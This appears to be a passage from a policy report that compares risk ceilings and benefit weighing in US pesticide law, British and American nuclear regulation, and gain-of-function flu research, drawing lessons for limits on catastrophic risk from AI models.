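Opponents of the pesticides sued and won in *Les v. Reilly*. The EPA cited the 1987 report and argued that an exception for trivial risks would make the system more sensible. Judge Schroeder didn't dispute this, and quoted a legal scholar who thought the clause unwise. But she found its wording clear, and noted that regulators had read it as an absolute ban for 30 years while Congress repeatedly re-enacted it. "If there is to be a change," she wrote, "it is for Congress to direct." The EPA revoked the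 approvals and, in *Revocation of Certain Food Additive Regulations* (1994), rejected requests for a delay.

The regulator responsible for enforcing the limit had decided that it was too strict, and the court stopped the regulator from loosening it alone, which is what supporters of fixed limits want courts to do. But the ruling also left a poorly designed limit in force until Congress acted.

### Saccharin and the public

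Congress had overridden the Delaney clause once before. In March 1977 the FDA announced a ban on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because rats fed large doses of it in Canadian tests had developed bladder cancer. According to Time, a person would have had to drink at least 800 cans of diet soda a day to get an equivalent dose. The FDA had already banned cyclamate, another artificial sweetener, so saccharin was the only approved one left.

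Shoppers rushed to stock up on saccharin. In some congressional offices, two out of every three letters and phone calls were about it. Representative Andrew Jacobs proposed a label that read "Warning: the Canadians have determined that saccharin is dangerous to your rats' health." Other members introduced bills to overturn the ban or let the FDA judge whether such test results were reasonable grounds for a ban. Few members wanted to write a new limit themselves because, a Senate aide said, they dreaded "voting how much cancer is to be allowed in food".

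The FDA soon offered to allow saccharin as a tablet or powder but not in prepared food and drink. Congress was not satisfied and suspended the ban for 18 months, as American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine* recounts. Congress repeatedly renewed the suspension but left the Delaney clause unchanged, and products containing saccharin carried a warning label instead.

Later research favored saccharin. The FDA dropped its proposed ban in 1991, and Food Engineering reported that federal scientists had since removed saccharin from their list of carcinogens. But Congress couldn't have known this in 1977, when the animal evidence pointed to cancer. The public pressure came from people who wanted diet soda and found the rat tests absurd, and it might have been just as strong if saccharin had been dangerous.

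### The 1996 reform

In 1996, Congress replaced the rules for pesticides with the Food Quality Protection Act. Some chemical companies liked the law because it saved products that the Delaney clause threatened, and many environmentalists liked it because it tightened the rules for other products. The Senate debated it for 28 seconds, according to *Good Bye Pesticide*, a Cato Institute article critical of the law. The Delaney clause still covers food additives other than pesticides.

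Raw and processed foods now have the same standard. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the EPA may allow a residue only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure to it, including exposure outside their diet. This is a fixed limit above zero. The EPA can allow a tiny risk of cancer, but farmers' need for a pesticide ordinarily can't justify a larger one.

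There is a narrow exception for pesticides, such as many carcinogens, for which the EPA can't identify a completely harmless dose. The EPA may keep an existing residue limit that fails the ordinary test if the pesticide protects consumers from a health risk greater than the one from the residue, or if farmers need it to avoid "a significant disruption" in the nation's food supply. Even then, the yearly risk can't exceed 10 times the normal limit, and the lifetime risk can't exceed twice the normal limit.

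Suppose the normal limit is a 1-in-a-million risk of cancer over a 70-year life. Under the exception, the lifetime risk could rise to at most 2 in a million. A person could face 10 times the normal yearly risk for just under eight years, if the risk stayed at the normal limit in every other year. The EPA must review the exception after five years and withdraw or change the residue limit if the conditions no longer hold. The residue must also meet the ordinary safety standard for infants and children, whatever its benefits.

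So Congress passed a law that allows benefits to be weighed against risk but caps the risk, even during a severe food shortage. The exception favors older products, because the EPA can use it only to keep or adjust an existing limit. A new pesticide has to meet the ordinary standard, however useful it is.

A fixed standard can also take a long time to enforce. Campaigners spent more than a decade trying to get the EPA to ban chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that can harm the nervous system. As Chervenak recounts in *Incorrect & Pernicious*, a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had to ban its use on food crops unless it could find those uses safe. The agency couldn't, so it banned them in 2021. Two years later, a different appeals court set aside the ban in a case involving sugarbeet growers.

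### Did the predicted losses come true?

Both FIFRA and the food-supply exception depend on forecasts of what farmers would lose without a pesticide. Moore and Villarejo (1996), in *Pesticide Cancellation and Kentucky Windage*, checked some of these forecasts for ethyl parathion, an insecticide that had injured many farm workers before the EPA canceled it in 1991. Economists had used a single entomologist's estimate to predict that California lettuce growers on land prone to root aphids would lose 25% of their crop. They put the total cost at $16.7 million a year for growers and $14.3 million for consumers.

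A lawsuit had brought to light 2,045 yield records from six large growers, covering 1985 to 1992. Moore and Villarejo used them to compare yields on the same fields before and after the cancellation and found no statistically significant difference. The forecasters had failed to mention that growers had already cut their use of parathion on lettuce to less than a quarter of its early-1980s level. The economic models also left out the value of preventing injuries to workers.

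The records cover only a short period after the cancellation, and the comparison didn't single out the aphid-prone land. A small loss, such as the 5% that the US Department of Agriculture had assumed, is also harder to rule out than a loss of 25%. Forecasts of this kind aren't always so far off. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons of predictions with outcomes and found only a slight tendency to overestimate both the costs and the benefits of regulation. In the parathion case, however, one expert's guess became a precise-looking benefit estimate of many millions of dollars. A regulator who relied on that estimate would have tolerated more harm to farm workers than the real benefit justified.

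### How fixed ceilings fail

Much of the trouble with the Delaney clause came from setting the limit at zero. The EPA spent much effort deciding whether a pesticide caused cancer at all, when it could have been working out which pesticides caused the most. The rule also became stricter as laboratory methods improved, because chemists could find traces they would once have missed. An AI developer can't prove that its model has no chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so a zero limit would amount to banning any model that might. Some people want such a ban. A regulator who wants to allow some models and refuse others needs a limit above zero and has to be willing to defend it in public, which members of Congress dreaded doing in 1977.

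Applying a limit only to new products can keep people using more dangerous old ones. If an old AI model will readily help someone make a weapon and its replacement has much better safeguards, blocking the replacement because of a small remaining risk could leave everyone less safe. The comparison with fosetyl-Al is imperfect, because a new fungicide mostly does the old one's job, whereas a more capable AI model may also create dangers that no earlier model did. Regulators can avoid much of the problem by holding old models to the same limit, although they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

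Even a well-designed limit needs public support, and the saccharin case suggests that support is hardest to keep once people rely on a product and have no substitute. A limit on AI could face the same pressure if regulators tried to withdraw a model that millions of people used at work every day, because users would have to give up something they valued over a catastrophe that hadn't happened. Enforcing the limit before release would probably be easier. Legislators could also agree in advance on a small, temporary exception like the one in the 1996 law, so that they had an alternative to suspending the whole limit when voters complained.

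## Nuclear power: limits that hold whatever the benefit, and cost weighing below them

In 1988, British regulators considering nuclear power published the highest risk of death that a large industrial plant should impose on anyone living nearby. American regulators also enforce a limit on the risk from nuclear plants, but have never expressed it as a number. In both countries, regulators weigh the cost of extra safety only when a plant's risk is below the limit. A plant above the limit can't ordinarily run just because people need the electricity.

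### The British scheme

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought judgments about tolerable risk should be based on public opinion, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after a second inquiry. The document gave figures for the three zones of the ALARP scheme.

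| Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they gain |
| Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, except keep it there |

HSE calls risks in the middle zone "tolerable" rather than "acceptable". People put up with such risks to secure a benefit, but they expect the operator to keep reducing them.

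In 1992 HSE wrote that a risk above the upper limit could not be justified "in any ordinary circumstances". It was more explicit in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which set out the scheme for hazards in general and called such a risk "unacceptable whatever the level of benefits associated with the activity". The operator must reduce the risk or give up the activity, unless there are "exceptional reasons" for keeping it. HSE doesn't list these reasons, though it notes that what people tolerate may differ in peace and war. A minister might use this exception to permit an activity with a very large benefit, but would have to argue that the case was exceptional, and couldn't simply claim that the benefit outweighed the risk.

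HSE sets a ceiling out of fairness to individuals. If everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, benefits to other people can't justify taking it away. However, HSE saw that relying on such rights alone could lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend far too much on preventing them. It therefore applies the fairness test at the top of the risk scale and mostly weighs costs below it.

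### How HSE chose the numbers

HSE first set a limit for workers, a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted around 1990. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE decided that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter and set it at 1 in 10,000, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For the lower boundary it chose 1 in a million, roughly the yearly risk of being electrocuted at home, because a risk that small doesn't lead people to change their behavior.

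Miners and roofers accept their risks in exchange for wages, so HSE made a judgment about benefits when it chose the ceiling. Like Chauncey Starr, HSE inferred what people would tolerate from what they already did, but it wanted only a maximum, so it didn't need his doubtful formula. The factor of ten between workers and the public is a judgment, and HSE gave no calculation for it.

Michael Barnes led the second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, and wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the ceiling for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because new designs could broadly meet it. Better engineering led to the stricter standard, without any need to reconsider the value of electricity.

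Few British employers come close to the limits on risk. HSE estimated that most people living near a nuclear plant built to its principles would face a risk of about 1 in a million a year. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 14,600 mining and quarrying workers was killed at work, while the limit for workers was 1 in 1,000. HSE admitted that its limits "rarely bite", partly because public concern usually forces action long before a risk reaches them.

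### Weighing costs below the ceiling

Most safety decisions therefore fall in the middle zone, where operators compare the cost of a measure with the harm it would prevent. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. Suppose 1,000 people near a plant each face a 1 in 20,000 risk of death a year, and a new cooling system would halve this risk for 40 years. The system would prevent one death on average, so if it cost £3 million it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. HSE would probably still require it, because operators near the upper limit must spend the most in proportion to the harm prevented. If each person's risk were only 1 in 500,000 a year, the same system would prevent 0.04 deaths, worth £40,000, and the operator could reasonably refuse to install it.

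This calculation excludes the value of the plant's electricity. HSE wrote that it was for "Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power" against the risks. Parliament could decide that nuclear power wasn't worth having even if every plant met the limits. HSE also says that it will consider banning an activity whose benefits can't justify its risks. A plant below the ceiling can thus be rejected because its benefits are too small, but large benefits can't ordinarily justify a plant above it. This is close to capped weighing, with the decisions divided between a regulator and a legislature.

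HSE was less firm about the combined risk from many reactors. In 1988 it suggested that a whole program of modern reactors should cause no more than one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it had concluded that it couldn't say how many future reactors would be too many. It expected governments to approve stations one at a time and to judge the total risk broadly, taking into account "whatever benefit society chooses to assign to nuclear power". A limit on the risk from each AI model would also leave open how many models would be too many. That question may be more urgent for AI, because companies can release models much faster than they can build power stations.

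### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk does little to prevent very large accidents. If a plant had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone in a nearby city, each resident's risk would be 1 in 10,000, the most the British limit for individuals allows. Regulators therefore often add a separate limit for accidents with many victims.

HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site should have a probability of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on Canvey Island, a cluster of hazardous installations on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk remaining after safety improvements to be just tolerable.

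The Dutch limit is much stricter. For an accident that kills at least 10 × *N* people, the highest permitted probability per year is

10⁻⁵ / *N*².

Dutch regulators first developed this limit for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas, and later extended it to other hazardous sites. Dutch nuclear rules use the same scale for immediate deaths.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest permitted probability per year | Probability × deaths |
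|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook, explains that a limit of this kind needs a starting point and a slope. If an accident with ten times the deaths had to be ten times rarer, the last column would stay the same, and the regulator would treat every expected death equally. Under the Dutch rule, the larger accident has to be a hundred times rarer. This in effect gives each death in an accident that kills 1,000 a hundred times the weight of a death in an accident that kills ten.

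There are good reasons for giving large accidents some extra weight. HSE pointed out that they cause fear, economic disruption and loss of land, and raise questions about accountability, in a way that the same number of separate deaths doesn't. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, a steep slope also favors designs that can't produce a very large accident. But these reasons don't show that the right exponent is two. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, money spent on making a one-in-a-million disaster even rarer might be better spent on road safety.

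Regulators haven't agreed on an answer. When the Danish EPA (2009) reviewed European practice, it saw a growing consensus around a limit as steep as the Dutch one. But TÜV Rheinland found that regulators' upper limits differed by a factor of more than 100, and it questioned the merits of the Dutch limit because it was so restrictive. For an accident with 50 deaths, the Dutch formula permits a probability of 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's figure. The gap would be larger for greater disasters, since the formula sets no maximum number of deaths and could in principle extend to human extinction.

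### Adequate protection in the United States

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, American regulators must make sure that nuclear plants provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress didn't define the phrase. The job now belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which must decide, among other things, when the owner of an existing plant has to install a newly developed safety feature, a change known as backfitting.

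In 1985 the NRC issued a rule that it would require a backfit only if the change substantially increased safety and the increase justified the cost. The rule made exceptions for changes needed to prevent "undue risk", which the NRC treats as equivalent to inadequate protection. But the NRC's explanation of the rule suggested that it would still consider costs whenever it revised its view of what undue risk meant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider costs when deciding whether to require backfits.

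In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), Judge Abner Mikva of the D.C. Circuit found two tiers in the Atomic Energy Act. In the lower tier, the NRC must determine what adequate protection requires and impose it on every plant "regardless of costs". Adequate protection isn't absolute protection, so further improvements will always be possible. These fall in the upper tier, where the NRC may consider costs and even use a strict cost-benefit test. The court struck down the 1985 rule because it allowed the NRC to consider costs in the lower tier.

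In 1988, the NRC issued a new rule that explicitly barred the agency from considering costs when deciding what adequate protection means. The same court upheld the rule in 1989, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

The 1987 ruling dealt with the cost of safety and didn't mention the benefits of nuclear power, but it leaves little room to weigh them. If a plant's owner can't afford adequate protection, the plant has to close, even if a city depends on it. British operators are in the same position, since HSE enforces its basic requirements "even if to do so would put the employer out of business".

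The main weakness of the American ceiling is that it has no general definition of adequate protection. The NRC decided in 1990 that it didn't need one. It presumes that a plant which follows its regulations is safe enough, and it can demand more if it learns of a new hazard. This flexibility is useful, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the NRC has moved the ceiling, whereas HSE would have to change a published number to move its own.

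### The 1986 safety goals and the comparison with coal

The NRC has numerical safety goals, which it adopted after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a reactor partly melted. A presidential commission on the accident wanted the NRC to explain its safety philosophy more clearly. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards produced the first draft in 1980. The committee used coal as its benchmark. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more than a large reactor generates in a year. It proposed that a nuclear plant producing the same amount should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths, the lowest estimate for coal, and ideally fewer than two.

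The final version, from 1986, sets two qualitative goals. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of "viable competing technologies" for making electricity. The NRC measures progress towards both goals with two numerical limits. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. At the time, accidents killed about 1 in 2,000 Americans a year and cancer about 1 in 500, so the limits came to roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

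The NRC chose 0.1% because it thought people living near a plant would then have no special reason to worry about it. The number doesn't depend on coal or the price of electricity. The comparison with coal remains only in the second goal, as a limited kind of benefit weighing. A nuclear plant gets credit for the harm it prevents by replacing another source of power, but not for jobs, profits or cheap electricity. This credit shrinks as competing technologies get cleaner, so a reactor that was clearly safer than a coal plant in 1986 might not be clearly safer than a wind farm today.

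In 1981 Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, proposed his own upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, with a design target of 1 in 100 million. He argued that companies' wish to protect their investment would often make them more careful than the public required, since a core meltdown ruins an expensive plant. But he accepted that this motive wouldn't lead them to pay for measures that protect only the neighbors, such as a containment building or a remote site. Similarly, AI developers lose customers if a model is unreliable, but they would suffer only a small part of the harm if somebody used it to start a pandemic.

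### From a risk limit to a working rule

The NRC's staff use the safety goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough and whether a proposed backfit would make a substantial difference. The goals aren't conditions for a license. In 1990 the NRC said that estimates of a plant's total risk were still too uncertain for that. Koessler and colleagues see the staff's use of the goals as a precedent for using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds for AI.

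This approach only works if the substitute roughly matches the risk it stands for, and the NRC had trouble with that. The 1986 policy included a guideline that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years per reactor. The NRC spent several years trying to define a large release, but in 1993 its staff concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve, and the NRC gave up. It relied instead on two simpler measures: the chance of serious damage to the reactor core (no more than 1 in 10,000 a year) and the chance that the containment would then fail (about 1 in 10).

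The NRC found its mistake because it could calculate both sides of the comparison. Engineers have failure records for pumps and valves, and since a 1975 study they have been able to combine these into a risk estimate for a whole reactor. AI developers are more like reactor designers before 1975, who relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection because they couldn't estimate the probability of a serious accident. If a developer's capability threshold were a thousand times too loose or too strict, the developer might have no way of knowing.

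Even the NRC's methods don't cover deliberate harm. When the agency issued an earlier version of the goals in 1983, it left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It promised to keep them very low by other means. A limit on catastrophic risk from AI could hardly leave out deliberate harm, since one of the main dangers it would be meant to control is terrorists using a model to make a weapon.

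### Pressure to count benefits since 2024

The United States has recently moved towards giving benefits a larger role. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Congress also told the agency to remain consistent with the Atomic Energy Act, including its requirement of adequate protection.

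President Trump went further in a May 2025 executive order, which accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without properly considering the downsides of such caution. The order directed the NRC to consider the benefits of more nuclear power for the economy and national security, alongside safety, health and the environment. It also told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer. It gave the NRC until February 2026 to propose a wholesale revision of its regulations and until November 2026 to finish it.

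How much this matters depends on where in the process the NRC counts the benefits. If it uses them to justify faster reviews, or to drop backfits that add little safety, it stays within the upper tier, where the court has allowed it to consider costs since 1987. Using them to decide what adequate protection means would turn a fixed ceiling into a benefit-weighted limit. An executive order can't amend the Atomic Energy Act, and Mikva read the Act to mean that adequate protection concerns only health and safety, which would count against such a change. But opponents might struggle to prove that the NRC had made it. Because no published number defines adequate protection, the NRC could relax many separate requirements and maintain that each plant was still adequately safe.

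### Do strict limits cost lives?

Supporters of looser rules argue that excessive caution about nuclear power kills people. When regulation makes reactors slow and expensive to build, power companies burn more coal and gas, and nuclear regulators are not held responsible for the deaths this pollution causes. The advisory committee estimated in 1980 that a coal plant replacing a large reactor for five years would kill roughly 50 to 1,000 people. If the reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that eventually killed 1,000 people, its expected toll over the same five years would be 0.05 deaths. Even if an accident were a hundred times more likely, the expected toll would be 5 deaths, still far fewer than from coal.

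This is a strong argument for building reactors where the alternative is coal, but a weaker one for raising HSE's upper limit on risk. Most people near British plants face a risk far below that limit, so raising it would allow few extra reactors. If rules are making nuclear power too expensive, the problem is more likely to be in the middle zone, where regulators can already consider costs, or in the time they take to reach decisions. The alternative also isn't always coal, and a reactor saves far fewer lives if it replaces wind or solar power.

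Opponents can also object to what the calculation leaves out. The people who live closest to a reactor bear most of its risk, while those who breathe cleaner air because of it may live hundreds of miles away. The American goals count deaths but not contaminated land, which can be one of the largest losses from a nuclear accident. A serious accident can also harm the industry, and the NRC warned in 1986 that severe damage to a reactor core could erode public confidence in nuclear power even if nobody outside the plant was hurt. If countries then closed their reactors and burned more coal, the added pollution could kill more people than the radiation did.

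AI developers can similarly argue that delaying a model which would speed up medical research also causes deaths. The coal comparison is much better supported, because engineers know how much electricity a reactor will produce, and coal plants were already killing people when the advisory committee made its estimate. Even so, the committee's figures for coal deaths differed by a factor of 20.

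## Research on dangerous pathogens: pandemic risk weighed against predicted scientific benefit

A virus that escaped from a laboratory could kill people in every country, whereas a nuclear accident mostly harms the region around the plant. Since 2011, American officials have argued over whether to fund experiments that could make dangerous pathogens deadlier or more contagious. For much of that time they used a benefit-weighted limit, and virologists who did such research made many of the forecasts of benefit.

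### The bird flu experiments

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve in nature to cause a pandemic. Fouchier called his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

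In late 2011, officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, to review the teams' draft papers. The board recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the research. In March 2012 it changed its mind and supported full publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The teams had already made the viruses by then, so the board could affect who learned about the work but not whether the teams risked an accident. The United States had no general policy for deciding on such experiments beforehand, as Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

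Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues defended their research but agreed in January 2012 to pause it for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year. In February 2013 the US health department, which had funded both teams, set seven conditions for funding more H5N1 research of this kind. Two of the conditions were that the research address a question important to public health and that there be no safer way to answer it.

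For Epstein, the most important condition was that the altered virus could also arise in nature. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never arise in nature, people would probably need protection from it only if it escaped from the laboratory that made it, so research on it would carry a large risk for little benefit.

In 2014, US government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. These incidents made the risk of accidents harder to dismiss, though none involved altered pandemic viruses. That October, the White House paused federal funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected 18 NIH projects and was to last until the government had a new policy.

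### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, supported the pause. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they multiplied four factors to estimate how many deaths to expect from one laboratory working for one year on a deadly, easily spread flu virus.

| Factor | Low | High |
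|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker catches the virus in a given year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that this infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Share of the world's 7 billion people who catch it | 24% | 38% |
| Share of those people who die | 1% | 60% |
| **Expected deaths per laboratory-year** | **about 2,000** | **about 1.4 million** |

The first factor comes from American records of 4 accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. Together, the first two factors give a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% a year that the laboratory starts a pandemic. The last two give the number of deaths if it does, about 17 million at the low end. Lipsitch and Inglesby print 2 million, which seems to be a mistake, because only 17 million leads to their total of 2,000. They also rounded intermediate results, and the factors in the high column actually multiply to about 1.9 million.

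They repeated the calculation with records from NIH's own laboratories, where workers had 3 infections in 634,500 hours, or about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. The result was between 10,000 and over 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby presented these numbers as a starting point. The real risk could be lower because most of this research takes place in laboratories with extra safeguards, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It could be higher if the work moved to countries with weaker safety standards. Their figures leave out theft and deliberate release.

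### Fouchier's much lower estimate

Fouchier replied that general accident records were of little use for estimating the risk at his own laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) calculated that an infection there would spread to other people less than once every 33 billion years. That is about 40 million times less likely than Lipsitch and Inglesby's high estimate of the chance of a pandemic. The table shows where the difference comes from.

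| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Reduces the estimate by a factor of |
|---|---|
| No recorded infection involved a virus, and only 10 people have access to his laboratory | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine leaves one contact instead of about 100 | 100 |
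| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 |

Some of these factors are based on evidence. For example, flu vaccines prevent about 65% of infections in healthy adults, and early treatment with antiviral drugs prevents about 80%. Other factors are assumptions. Fouchier had no measurement of how much the cabinets and training helped, so he assumed a factor of at least 10, which he considered conservative.

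Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, pointed out that the record of no viral infections in the first row doesn't show that the risk is zero. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years, or about 0.15% a year, close to the 0.2% they had used. Workers had also caught infections in high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and many such infections go unreported.

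A larger problem is that Fouchier multiplied the safeguards' risk reductions together, as if the failure of one didn't make the failure of another more likely. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Fouchier thought an exposure was unlikely to go unnoticed, because his staff monitor the equipment closely. But if one did, both safeguards would fail and the risk from that exposure would be 500 times higher. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, the overall estimate would rise about fiftyfold. The risk would still be tiny, but the other safeguards may also fail together, and a single careless laboratory elsewhere could matter more than all of Fouchier's safeguards.

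These risk estimates differ so much that the choice between them largely determines whether the benefits justify the research. On Fouchier's figures, research on even a virus that could kill 1.4 billion people adds at most about 0.04 expected deaths a year, so almost any useful discovery would justify it. If natural pandemics kill an average of 10 million people every 30 years, and one laboratory's research could reduce that toll by 1%, it would save about 3,300 lives a year. That is more than Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate of the deaths the laboratory would cause, but only about 1/400 of their high estimate.

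A fixed limit borrowed from nuclear safety wouldn't settle the matter either. Across 7 billion people, 2,000 expected deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 3.5 million per person, low enough that HSE usually wouldn't require further reductions. The high estimate gives a risk of 1 in 5,000, twice HSE's upper limit. The Dutch formula for accidents with many victims is much stricter. For 10 million deaths, it would allow a yearly probability of only 1 in 10¹⁷, which even Fouchier's laboratory would exceed.

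### The claimed benefits

Supporters of the ferret studies said the results would help researchers develop vaccines before a pandemic and help health officials recognize dangerous strains in birds. They also valued the knowledge itself.

The argument that the experiments would help vaccine development was fairly weak. A natural pandemic strain might differ from the laboratory strain, so a vaccine against the laboratory strain might not work well against it. Some governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the results had changed anyone's preparations.

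The idea for surveillance was to look for the same mutations in wild viruses and respond early if they appeared. But a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus. One mutation that researchers had come to see as a warning sign appeared in some samples of the 2009 swine flu virus without making it deadlier or more contagious. Nobody had ever detected a pandemic flu strain in people before the pandemic began. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that the experiments gave surveillance teams some useful data, but thought reliable predictions were still far off.

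The strongest claimed benefit was basic knowledge. Some experts had doubted that H5N1 could spread between mammals, and the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall and his colleagues argued that only an experiment could show for certain that it could. Critics replied that ferrets aren't people, so the question that mattered for public health was still open. Casadevall and Michael Imperiale answered that if ferret results are a poor guide to what happens in people, the viruses are also less of a danger to people. This is a good reply, but it also works against Fouchier. He relied on the difference between ferrets and people to lower his estimate of the risk, but a virus that is poorly adapted to humans is also less useful for predicting the next pandemic.

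*The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* (Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale, 2023) made a broader case for "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. Such experiments helped to show that genes are made of DNA, and companies make synthetic insulin by giving cells a new function. These large benefits came from work with no comparable risk of a pandemic, so they don't show that making a flu virus more contagious is worthwhile.

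Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the debate had started from the wrong comparison, because NIH could spend the same money on other flu research instead. They argued that the relevant benefit was whatever the risky experiments would add beyond that research. Supporters often said that basic research brings benefits nobody can foresee. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed, but pointed out that the same is true of the safer research that would replace these experiments.

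The government's own test for alternatives was narrower, covering only safer methods that could answer the same scientific question. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, objected that a different experiment can serve the same values without answering the same question. For example, a dangerous experiment may be the only way to learn whether a particular virus can become contagious in mammals. But if the aim is to save lives in a pandemic, research on a vaccine against all types of flu might do more good, and the government's test would exclude it.

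### The Gryphon assessment

During the funding pause, NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent analysis, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The eight-month study assessed accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits separately. Casagrande (2016), who led the study, explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that it measured a form of marginal risk, namely how much riskier research on altered viruses was than research on natural ones.

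*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the yearly chance of an accident in American research of this kind causing a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Gryphon considered deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents. Its estimate was less pessimistic than that of Lipsitch and Inglesby, who had reached a similar range, 0.01% to 0.1%, for a single laboratory rather than the whole country. By Fouchier's figures, even a hundred American laboratories as safe as his would together pose a risk thousands of times below Gryphon's lowest estimate.

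Gryphon found the benefits harder to assess than the risks. NSABB had asked for a comparison with what other approaches could achieve, but Casagrande told the board in 2015 that there was too little data to quantify benefits such as better vaccines and drugs, so Gryphon would describe them in words. Its analysis therefore couldn't produce a break-even probability, because it had a range for the expected loss but no estimate of the benefits in the same units. Selgelid warned before the process ended that it might not be obvious whether benefits described in words outweighed risks expressed in numbers. Officials who already favored the research and those who opposed it could each read the assessment as support for their position.

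### Who bears the risk

Even precise estimates of the risks and benefits would not have shown how they were distributed. Selgelid argues that justice requires people to share both fairly. Research is less acceptable if its risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, or if nobody would compensate them for the harm. A pandemic could reach every country, but a new vaccine would probably reach rich countries first, and some poor countries lack the hospitals and surveillance systems to use early warnings. The researchers gain funding and prestige if the work succeeds.

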